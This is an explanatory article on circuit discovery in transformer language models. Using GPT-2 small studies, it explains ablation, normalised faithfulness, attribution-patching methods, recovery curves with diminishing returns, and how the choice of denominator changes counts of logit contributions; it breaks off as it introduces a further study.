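# Diminishing returns in circuit recovery: how a model's behaviour is spread over many weak components

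## Circuits, ablation and the share of performance recovered

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the small part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers rank a network's internal connections by how much each one seems to matter for the behaviour, then check how well the network performs when only the top-ranked connections carry real information. A few hundred connections can restore most of the performance, while the last few per cent can take thousands more. Researchers disagree about how much of these diminishing returns comes from the network and how much from the way they measure performance, and about what the pattern implies for the algorithm the network uses.

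### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

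The picture of this process that circuit research relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On their view the layers don't so much replace the vector as add to it. Every head and every MLP block takes the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write it as a recursion: a layer's output equals its input, plus the output of each head in the layer, plus the output of the MLP block. Unroll that through all the layers and the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP block has added along the way. (This leaves out biases and a rescaling step, layer normalisation, as people usually do.)

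A component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off separately. Here it is usually a head or an MLP block, but it can also be a single neuron or learned feature. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a late component contains a separate term for each earlier component. A researcher can therefore change head A's term in the input to head B without changing it anywhere else. An edge is a single connection of this kind, from the output of A to the input of B. The components and edges make up the computation graph, and a circuit is a subset of them that someone proposes is responsible for one behaviour.

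Most of the work below uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and researchers keep returning to it because they can test it exhaustively. Its 12 layers each have 12 heads and one MLP block, making 156 components in total. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives its edge count as 32,491. The count is this high partly because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions the head draws on, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Researchers commonly treat the three as separate destinations, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) does. Counted that way, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

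### Two standard tasks

A circuit is always defined for a particular behaviour, so each study needs a task, a score and a set of prompts. Two tasks are especially common.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. At zero, the model assigns the two names equal probability, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of the correct name by about 2.7. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

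The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Each prompt is an unfinished sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. Because there are many right answers, the score is a probability difference, the total probability on endings above 32 minus the total on endings of 32 or below. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on average.

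Each prompt also has a corrupted twin, a sentence with the same structure that lacks the crucial information. For Greater-Than, the twin has "1701" where the original has "1732", so nothing in it favours endings above 32 over lower ones. For IOI, researchers have built the twin in several ways. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov changed only the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Others swap the two names, which makes the formerly wrong answer right.

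### Ablation

To test whether a component or edge matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its value with something uninformative, and measure how the score changes. They first have to decide what counts as uninformative.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It's the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value for the network. A head might output roughly the same large vector on every prompt, and later components may depend on that constant. Removing it can badly damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average value over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set was the sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever stays constant across those sentences, such as the fact that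 a name comes next, and loses whatever varies, such as which name it is.

Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt, usually a corrupted version of the original. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They cite an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages pushes a network into states that no real input would produce, whereas a resampled value is one the component actually takes.

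These options test slightly different things. In Miller and colleagues' IOI example, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name at all should ablate with zeros, while one who takes that for granted and wants only the components that select between the names should ablate with averages. The ablation method also changes how much performance a given circuit appears to recover.

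Testing a whole circuit means ablating everything outside it at once. To do this with resampled values, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, but assemble each component's input from two sources. Edges inside the circuit deliver the sender's current output, while edges outside it deliver the sender's stored, corrupted output. The current output can differ from that of an ordinary clean run, because a head in the circuit may itself receive partly corrupted input and pass on the effects. A circuit containing every edge is equivalent to the intact model, and one containing no edges reproduces the corrupted run.

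### The recovered share

Those two extremes give the scale its endpoints. A raw logit difference of 3 means little by itself, because nobody can tell from it how well the intact model does or how well a completely ablated one would do. Subtracting the corrupted score makes the fully ablated model come out at zero. Dividing by the gap between clean and corrupted makes the intact model come out at one:

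F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

F is the recovered share, which papers usually call faithfulness or normalised faithfulness. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same ratio.

This example uses invented logits for the Mary and John prompt. On the clean run, "Mary" gets 16 and "John" gets 12, a difference of 4. On the corrupted run, "Mary" gets 13 and "John" gets 14, a difference of −1. With only the circuit's edges intact, "Mary" gets 15 and "John" gets 12, a difference of 3. Then F = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5, or 80%. The remainder, the part of the gap the circuit doesn't recover, is 20%.

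Some published percentages use a different formula. Wang and colleagues reported that their hand-built IOI circuit of 26 heads achieves 87% of the model's performance, which they calculated by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without a corrupted baseline. In the invented example, that method would give 3/4, or 75%, where F gives 80%. The two agree only when the corrupted score is zero or the circuit's score exactly matches the clean one. The baseline also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. If swapping the names lowered the corrupted difference to −4, a circuit with a difference of 3 would have an F of 7/8. Percentages from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable unless the baselines match.

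F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't strictly a fraction of a whole. It is negative whenever the circuit does worse than the corrupted run. If the circuit's difference in the example were −2, F would be −1/5. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured F = −1.08 on IOI in a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small, with 32 edges kept. According to Elimadi, this is probably because edges are ranked by the size of their effect, regardless of its direction, so some of the first edges added to the circuit push towards the wrong name.

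The same fact explains values above 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reliably lower the logit of the correct name, and called them negative name mover heads. A circuit that leaves out these heads can score higher than the full model. If its logit difference were 5 in the example, F would be 6/5. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit edge by edge, using mean ablation at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified. The median score was well above 100%, though this was on the plain ratio instead of F. A score of 120% is no better evidence that the circuit matches the model than a score of 80%, because both are 20 points away from 100%.

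Some studies report "loss recovered" instead. Loss is a score where lower is better, most often the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The formula is the same, with loss replacing the score in all three places. If the loss is 0.7 on the clean run, 2.7 on the corrupted run and 1.1 for the circuit, the ratio is (1.1 − 2.7) / (0.7 − 2.7) = (−1.6) / (−2.0), which is again 80%. If the loss is the logit difference with its sign flipped, which is how Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov turn a score into a loss, then loss recovered and F are identical. With the logarithmic loss, they can differ for the same circuit, because the probability of "Mary" depends on the logits of all the tokens, not only those of "Mary" and "John".

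### How automated methods order the edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, tracing back from the output one group of heads at a time. Even a small model has 32,491 edges, so people soon wanted to automate the search. Most of what follows builds on three methods from 2023 and 2024.

Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It works by trial removal:

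1. Start with the complete graph and choose a threshold.
2. Go to the output, pick one of the edges entering it, and replace that edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the thinned model's predictions with the intact model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the divergence has grown by less than the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
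4. Do the same for every other edge entering that component, then move back towards the input, component by component.

In ACDC, a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges out of about 32,000, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. It doesn't produce a ranking, but rerunning it at different thresholds gives a series of circuits of different sizes. It tests each edge in a graph that has already lost others, so the order of testing can affect the result, and Conmy and colleagues report one case where it did. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the correct answer, including the negative name mover heads. ACDC also takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own run of the model.

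Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, got rid of most of that cost with edge attribution patching, or EAP. They built on a shortcut from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Instead of ablating an edge and measuring the change in the score, EAP estimates the change from the gradient, which says how steeply the score responds to a tiny change in the edge's value:

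attribution score = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

If an edge carries the value 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in that value, the estimated effect of ablating the edge is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. Real edges carry vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. One run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the estimates for all the edges. EAP averages each edge's estimates over many prompt pairs, sorts the edges by the absolute value of the average and keeps the top k. Because the ranking is fixed, it is easy to draw a recovery curve by varying k from 1 to 32,491 and plotting F(k), the share of performance recovered at each size.

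The estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between the attribution scores and the true effects of patching, meaning that the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effects. Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did on their three tasks. Perhaps a ranking can do well on that test by getting only the big edges right. If so, the result doesn't show whether EAP correctly orders the small edges, which make up the slow part of the curve.

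One source of error in EAP is that it uses the gradient at a single point, which can be zero even when the edge matters a great deal. Suppose the score rises by one unit as an edge's value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, ablating the edge lowers the score by one unit, but EAP estimates its effect as zero because the curve is flat at 3.

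In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to fix this problem. They blend the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, compute the gradient at each blend, and use the average gradient in the formula above. They settled on five steps. If the edge in the example moves in proportion to the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first step and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the score becomes −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the score is still inaccurate, but the method no longer misses the edge. In theory, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, which is still far less time than testing every edge.

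Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also built the circuit with a greedy search, still guided by absolute scores, instead of taking the top k edges. Taking the top k can leave some edges with no path from the input or none to the output, and those edges contribute nothing. The researchers pruned any such edges after the search. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the performance.

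Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four tasks and several models, and EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching, the slow procedure that EAP and EAP-IG approximate, was not always the best. This may be partly because its slowness limited Mueller and colleagues to fewer examples. They also point out that exact patching, like both gradient methods, scores each edge with all the others intact, but the effect of ablating many edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

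EAP-IG is still regularly used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares a newer attribution method, RelP, against integrated-gradients methods from the benchmark. Elimadi's September 2026 study ranks all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small using EAP-IG with the original five steps.

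## The recovery curve and where its returns diminish

The recovery curve, F(k) plotted against the number of edges kept, starts at 0 with no edges and ends at 1 with all of them. Its shape in between depends on the model, the task and the ranking.

The marginal return is the slope of this curve, or how much F rises per added edge. Between two sizes a and b, it equals (F(b) − F(a)) / (b − a). Returns diminish where this slope falls as k grows. For comparison, a curve that rose in a straight line through all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would have a marginal return of 1/32,491 everywhere, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per edge.

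The crossing size is the smallest k at which F reaches a chosen target, such as 90%. Someone who reports that a behaviour "needs 1,000 edges" usually means a crossing size. The number depends on the ranking as well as the model, because a better ranking could reach the target with fewer edges. Elimadi similarly notes that the reported sizes are the smallest that one fixed procedure found, and that smaller circuits may exist.

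### A worked case: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Elimadi's September 2026 study gives F at many sizes for the IOI task, so it is possible to calculate the returns directly. Elimadi took the released GPT-2 small, trained it on another billion tokens of web text in the ordinary way, and ranked its edges with EAP-IG. The test used 200 prompts, and each corrupted twin swapped the two names. Elimadi measured F at 16 sizes, each roughly double the one before. These are the larger ones, with the returns worked out from the published values:

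| Edges kept | F | Return per edge | Edges per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 6 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 35 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.87 to 0.89 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.91 to 0.98 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,140 |
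| 16,000 to 32,491 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,250 |

The top 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, bring F to 0.87. The next 7,000 add only 0.04, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per edge, which is a fiftieth of the return per edge between 512 and 1,000 edges. At around 1,000 edges, the return per edge drops below the straight-line average of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ and stays below it.

Recovery is slow in the tail, but it doesn't slow steadily. The return per edge is more than three times as high between 8,000 and 16,000 edges as between 4,000 and 8,000. Rounding can't explain the increase. The published values have two decimals, so the later gain is at least 0.06 and the earlier one at most 0.02. Some important edges may have poor attribution scores and sit far down the list, or some edges may do little until the edges they work with are also in the circuit. Elimadi didn't test either explanation.

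### Negative values and dips

At the start of the same curve, a single edge takes F from 0 to −0.97. F remains negative at every size Elimadi measured up to 64 edges, then reaches 0.13 at 128.

The probable cause is sorting by absolute score, which can first let in edges that favour the wrong name. Hanna and colleagues chose this rule on purpose, noting that picking the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but discard components that matter because they push against the right answer.

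Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, likewise report that sorting edges by absolute score can admit too many harmful ones. They tried reserving a fixed proportion of the circuit for edges with positive scores and filling the rest by absolute score. On their validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average distance between the curve and 1 from 0.041 to 0.022, but it worsened results on some other tasks. They also found that 9.1% of the edges in this setting, excluding those whose average score was almost exactly zero, had scores that changed sign across ten samples of prompts. Presumably most of these edges have small scores, which a little noise can push across zero. If so, the order of edges in the tail is partly arbitrary.

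Curves can also dip after rising. On Greater-Than, F for the same further-trained model is 0.92 at 256 edges, 0.89 at 512, 0.94 at 2,000, 0.87 at 4,000 and 0.97 at 8,000. The definition of F allows this. The added edges may push the model towards the wrong answer, or they may feed components whose other inputs are still corrupted. With only 200 prompts, some of the movement could also be noise.

Recovery sometimes dips as circuits grow, so the size at which it first crosses a threshold is less informative than it seems. Greater-Than first crosses 90% at 256 edges, but its circuits with 512 and 4,000 edges both score below 90%.

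### Equal accuracy, different tails

The ordinarily trained model was the control in a comparison with adversarially trained ones. In this form of adversarial training, an automated attack searches for small disturbances to the token vectors that raise the model's loss, and the model then trains on a mixture of clean and disturbed inputs. Elimadi trained six such models from the same starting point and on the same text, varying the size of the disturbance and its weight in training. Four passed a check that their resistance to a weak attack held against a stronger one.

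All seven models chose the right name on 99.4% to 99.6% of IOI prompts. Their crossing sizes were much less alike. This table compares the control with the adversarially trained model that best resisted attack:

| Target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

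All six adversarially trained models crossed 95% at 2,000 edges. Elimadi repeated the comparison with one pair of models trained on a different collection of web text, which crossed 95% at 2,000 and 8,000 edges. So models that do a task about equally well can have tails of very different lengths, at least when accuracy is the measure. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that training aimed directly at compact circuits also cut the number of edges needed, reducing the count for 90% of the full model's accuracy by a median factor of 5.2.

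It is less certain how much the tails differ in Elimadi's study. The tested sizes roughly double each time, so a crossing reported at 16,000 edges probably lies between 8,000 and 16,000, and one reported at 2,000 probably lies between 1,000 and 2,000. The ratio could therefore be anything from 4 to 16. The adversarially trained model's F also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000, before returning to 0.98 at 8,000. Under a stricter rule, where F must stay above 95% at every larger size tested, that model crosses at 8,000 edges and the other at 16,000, which reduces the advantage from eightfold to twofold.

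The design has other limits, most of which Elimadi acknowledges. All the experiments start from one small model. The circuit search ran once per model on one fixed set of 200 prompts, without resampling, so the curves have no error bars. This matters most in the tail, where the curve is nearly flat and a small error in F greatly changes the number of edges needed to reach a threshold. At the average return between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, an error of one percentage point shifts that number by about 1,750, compared with 35 between 512 and 1,000 edges. Elimadi also didn't repeat the ordinary training with a different random seed. The two ordinarily trained models, which differ only in their training text, crossed 95% at 16,000 and 8,000 edges, so some variation is likely.

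Greater-Than can't serve as a second test of the claim because the adversarially trained model was clearly worse at that task, with a probability difference of 0.44 compared with 0.67.

### Areas under the curve

A crossing size depends on one point of the curve. To compare ranking methods across all sizes, Mueller and colleagues defined two areas for their MIB benchmark. With k now standing for the proportion of edges kept, from 0 to 1, they are:

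CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the recovery curve, which equals the average of F over all sizes. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, so zero is best. If F were 0.8 at every size, CPR would be 0.8 and CMD would be 0.2. If F were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 but CMD would still be 0.2, because overshooting counts as an error in CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance. They approximate both areas by measuring F at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines.

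Nikankin and colleagues point out that the benchmark also sorts the edges differently for the two measures, by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. This greatly changes the curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85 for IOI in GPT-2 small. The curve is therefore only three percentage points away from 1 on average when edges are sorted by absolute score. With signed sorting, the average circuit far overshoots the full model, because the helpful edges come first and the harmful ones are still missing. The highest CPR listed for this task and model is 2.43, from a method that averages the scores of several others. F must still equal 1 once all the edges are included, so the signed curve has to come back down, and its tail contains edges with negative returns. A long tail of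 small gains is therefore partly a product of sorting by absolute score.

When Mueller and colleagues ordered the edges at random as a control, CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.75. A curve that stayed at 0 until half the edges were included, then rose in a straight line to 1, would give the same CMD. So a random half of the network probably recovers almost nothing, and the steep early rise in other curves shows that attribution scores pick out edges that matter.

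However, a recovery curve can have a low CMD and still have a long tail. The same calculation on Elimadi's published values gives a CMD of about 0.056 for the ordinarily trained model, even though crossing 95% takes up to half of the network. About 70% of that area comes from circuits larger than 1,000 edges.

The choice of axis can even reverse a ranking. MIB measures circuit size on a linear axis, where circuits of up to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small take up 3% of the width. Elimadi uses a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of k gets the same width and those circuits take up two thirds of it. On the logarithmic axis, the area under the IOI curve is 0.87 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 10.4 or so if F were 1 throughout. On a linear axis, the same values give areas of about 0.944 and 0.964, so the adversarially trained model scores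 higher. The ordinary model does better between 64 and 512 edges, which raises its logarithmic area, while the linear area mostly reflects the values of F above 1,000 edges.

The axis also affects how abrupt the slowdown looks. If every doubling of k added the same amount to F, the curve would be straight on a logarithmic axis, even though the return per edge halved each time. In Elimadi's ordinary IOI curve, however, successive doublings from 256 edges onwards add about 0.41, 0.14, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.02. The slowdown around 1,000 edges and the late rise therefore appear on both linear and logarithmic axes.

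### Curves that flatten early and curves that stay low

Not every behaviour has a long tail. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, that graded text on a scale from 1 to 5. The five tasks included judging grammar, comparing the meaning of two sentences and rating reviews. They used the expected rating as the score, the average of the five possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

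In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. On the grammar task, 100 of Gemma-3-12B's roughly 1.46 million candidate edges recovered 0.95 of the gap. On a task about judging response quality, five edges in Gemma-3-27B recovered 1.02 times the gap. Recovery with randomly selected edges stayed near zero throughout.

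The four exceptions don't all follow the same pattern. Gemma-3-12B's recovery stayed near zero through 200 edges on response quality and on reviews. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rose slowly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, while on reviews it peaked at around 0.40 and then gradually fell.

Two features of the test may help explain the early plateaus. First, Feldhus and colleagues report the median across prompt pairs, which can be near 1 even when recovery is poor on a sizeable minority of pairs. Second, they restore each chosen edge to its value from the clean run. A late edge restored this way carries the result of all the computation before it, whether or not the earlier edges are in the circuit, so five edges could carry a result that thousands of others produced. Hanna and colleagues use a more demanding procedure, in which components inside the circuit have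 to recompute their outputs from partly corrupted inputs. But Elimadi also describes the retained edges as carrying clean values, so this difference may not explain the contrast with the IOI curve. The contrast may instead come from differences in tasks and models.

At the other extreme, some curves stay low until the circuit includes many edges. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits behind answers to multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. With ordinary EAP-IG, they needed about 200,000 edges, over half the network, to reach an average score of 0.6. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG's ranking did no better than random selection until the circuit had about 100,000 edges. When they searched for a separate circuit for each question and kept the best of several candidates, they reached 0.6 with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total.

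The model and the questions were the same in both cases, so the fortyfold difference in crossing size came entirely from how Wu and Barez chose the edges. A curve that stays low may therefore reflect a poor ranking, and by itself is weak evidence of how many edges the model needs. Their 0.6 is a value of 1 − |1 − F|, with a minimum of zero, so a circuit with an F of either 0.6 or 1.4 would get that score. They introduced this score because F became erratic on single questions, where the gap between the clean and corrupted runs can be tiny. In one of their examples, the gap was 0.12 and F was 2.15.

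A behaviour can depend heavily on a few edges and still need many more to work properly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for telling animate things from inanimate ones in four models, including GPT-2. The circuits that could produce the behaviour alone were often large, yet ablating only the top 20 edges, with the rest of the network intact, brought F below 0.1 in all four models.

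### How the target changes the verdict

Whether a circuit counts as small depends on the target and on the unit. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits behind gendered predictions in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They set the target at 80% and tried circuits of increasing size, starting at 10,000 edges and adding 10,000 at a time. They describe the resulting circuits as quite small, since 10,000 edges is under 1% of the network and even 100,000 is under 7%. But their search could not have found a circuit smaller than 10,000 edges, which would be almost a third of the network in GPT-2 small.

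In Elimadi's data, which model has the smaller circuit depends on the recovery target. At 70% the ordinarily trained model does, at 85% the two models tie, and at 90% the adversarially trained model needs a quarter as many edges. In the pair trained on different text, the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit even at 70%. Elimadi sets the 70% result aside, arguing that anything below 85% doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit. Hanna and colleagues also aimed for 85%, but that threshold is a convention, and Veloso and Schütze's 80% is just as defensible.

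The way researchers corrupt the prompts also affects how strict a target is. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the model prefers the other name about as strongly as it preferred the original one, so an F of 0.5 means no preference. With this corruption, a circuit at 85% has only about 70% of the intact model's logit difference, and a circuit at 95% has about 90%. A 90% target with swapped names therefore requires about the same logit difference as an 80% target with corrupted prompts that leave the two names equally likely.

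## Counting contributions: concentrated, spread out and cancelling

The recovery curve comes from disabling most of a network and running what is left. A researcher can also count the components behind a prediction without disabling any. They run the model once, split the resulting logit into the amount each component added, and find the smallest number of components whose amounts make up most of the total. Depending on how the total is defined, the count for the same model and predictions can be 53 components or almost 24,000.

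### Splitting a logit into contributions

A token's logit is the dot product of the rescaled final vector with a stored vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. Because the final vector is a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each component. That term is the component's direct contribution:

direct contribution = (component's output · token's unembedding vector) / scale of the final vector

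Suppose vectors have only two entries. A token starts as (1, 0), a head adds (2, 1) and an MLP block adds (−1, 3), so the final vector is (2, 4). If the scale is 2 and the unembedding vector is (1, 0.5), the logit is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2. The starting vector contributes 0.5, the head 1.25 and the MLP block 0.25. These contributions add up to the logit of 2.

The scale depends on the whole final vector, so ablating the head would also change the scale applied to every other component. The terms add up only if the scale is held at its value from the actual run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this fixed-scale approximation and describes the sum as an approximate reconstruction of the logit.

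*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the token's own. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the useful quantity is how much a component raises this token's logit relative to the average logit. For a logit difference, as in the IOI task, a component's contribution is its contribution to the "Mary" logit minus its contribution to the "John" logit.

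A direct contribution covers only what a component itself adds to the final vector. In the IOI circuit, one group of heads works by changing where a later group attends. Counting direct contributions credits the later heads for copying the name, but gives the earlier heads little or no credit for directing them to it.

### When small contributions form a long tail

A list of contributions has a long tail if the low-ranked ones are each tiny but together make up a sizeable share of the total. Whether it has one depends on how fast the contributions shrink with rank and how many there are.

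Two examples show how much it matters how fast contributions shrink with rank. Each has 32,491 positive contributions, the number of edges in GPT-2 small. The contribution at rank r is 1/r in the first example (a power law with exponent 1) and 1/r² in the second (exponent 2).

| Exponent | Share of the largest item | Items for 50% | Items for 90% | Items for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 135 | about 10,900 | about 29,100 |
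| 2 | 61% | 1 | 6 | 61 |

With exponent 1, the first k items add up to roughly ln k + 0.58, so each tenfold increase in k adds the same amount, about 21% of the total. With exponent 2, the amount still missing after k items is roughly 1/k, so only 1% of the total is missing after 61 items.

The length of the list matters much more when the exponent is 1 than when it is 2. If the list were ten times as long, it would take 427 items instead of 135 to reach half the total with an exponent of 1, but with an exponent of 2 it would still take 6 items to reach 90% and 61 to reach 99%. At any exponent of 1 or below, the total grows without limit as the list gets longer, so a larger network would have a larger share of its total in the tail even if its top contributions stayed the same.

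A lopsided distribution of scores doesn't show how much the weak components contribute in total. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored the attention heads of six models by their contribution to a correct answer that the model has to retrieve from a text. In every model, a few heads had large positive scores and the vast majority were close to zero. But thousands of values close to zero can add up to almost nothing or to most of the total, depending on how close they are.

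Real recovery curves may not follow sums like these. Adding positive numbers from largest to smallest gives a curve that never falls and whose steps never grow, unlike Elimadi's IOI curve. The sums also assume that each item's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present, but an edge may add little once the circuit contains a substitute. So even if a recovery curve flattened exactly like the exponent-1 sum, the individual contributions could follow a different pattern.

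### Sparse features on the IOI task

Elimadi also counted attribution directly, using learned features instead of edges. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. This one had 12,288 features, an average of 32 of them active on each token, and covered the residual stream only at the input to block 8. Elimadi scored and sorted the features much as EAP does with edges.

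In the ordinarily trained GPT-2 small, 1,612 features were active at the names and the final token of the IOI prompts. Reaching 50% of the total absolute attribution took 48 of them, 80% took 193, and 90% took 343. That is about one feature per percentage point for the first 50%, and 15 per point between 80% and 90%. If attribution over the 1,612 features followed a power law with exponent 1, the same thresholds would take about 30, 330 and 730 features. The leading features are less dominant than this power law predicts, but the tail is considerably shorter. On Greater-Than, the thresholds took 14, 54 and 90 of 563 features.

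The adversarially trained model needed somewhat fewer features on IOI (43, 163 and 276 out of 1,196). The difference between the two models' edge counts at 95% recovery was much larger. The two measures can disagree because summing feature attributions at one layer doesn't test whether those features could produce the behaviour alone.

Elimadi's totals also add up absolute values, so a feature that favours the wrong name by 0.1 adds as much as one that favours the right name by 0.1. If many such effects cancel, the total is much larger than the logit difference it is supposed to explain.

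### Three denominators

When contributions have different signs, there are three obvious totals to take 90% of:

- the net, which adds all contributions with their signs
- the positive total, which adds only the contributions in favour of the token
- the absolute total, which adds the sizes of all contributions and ignores their signs

A logit might be the sum of five contributions of +2, a thousand of +0.05 and a thousand of −0.05. The small ones cancel, leaving a net of 10. The positive contributions add up to 60, and the absolute values of all the contributions add up to 110.

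| Denominator | Total | 90% of it | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Positives only | 60 | 54 | 885 |
| Absolute | 110 | 99 | 1,785 |

For the net and the positive total, the items enter from the most positive down. For the absolute total, they enter by size.

The net count of 5 depends on which items we choose to count. The running total reaches 10 after the five large items, climbs to 60 as the small positive items are added, then falls back to 10 as the negative ones are added. The five large items are therefore enough to add up to the net, but so are 200 of the small positive ones. Choosing the large ones is reasonable because they give the shortest list, but it assigns all the cancelling to the other items.

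The net total can also be close to zero, which makes each component's share of it unstable. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, who pass credit backwards through a whole network, therefore set a minimum size for their denominators. Without that minimum, dividing by a small net total would inflate the credit of every component that shared it.

### Fifty-three components or 23,971

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much the denominator matters in real language models. Oskin trained a new model with GPT-2 small's architecture but no bias terms. The components in this study are the model's 46,080 individual MLP neurons and attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that a head computes at each position before writing its output. Like a neuron's activation, each of these numbers is multiplied by its own fixed vector.

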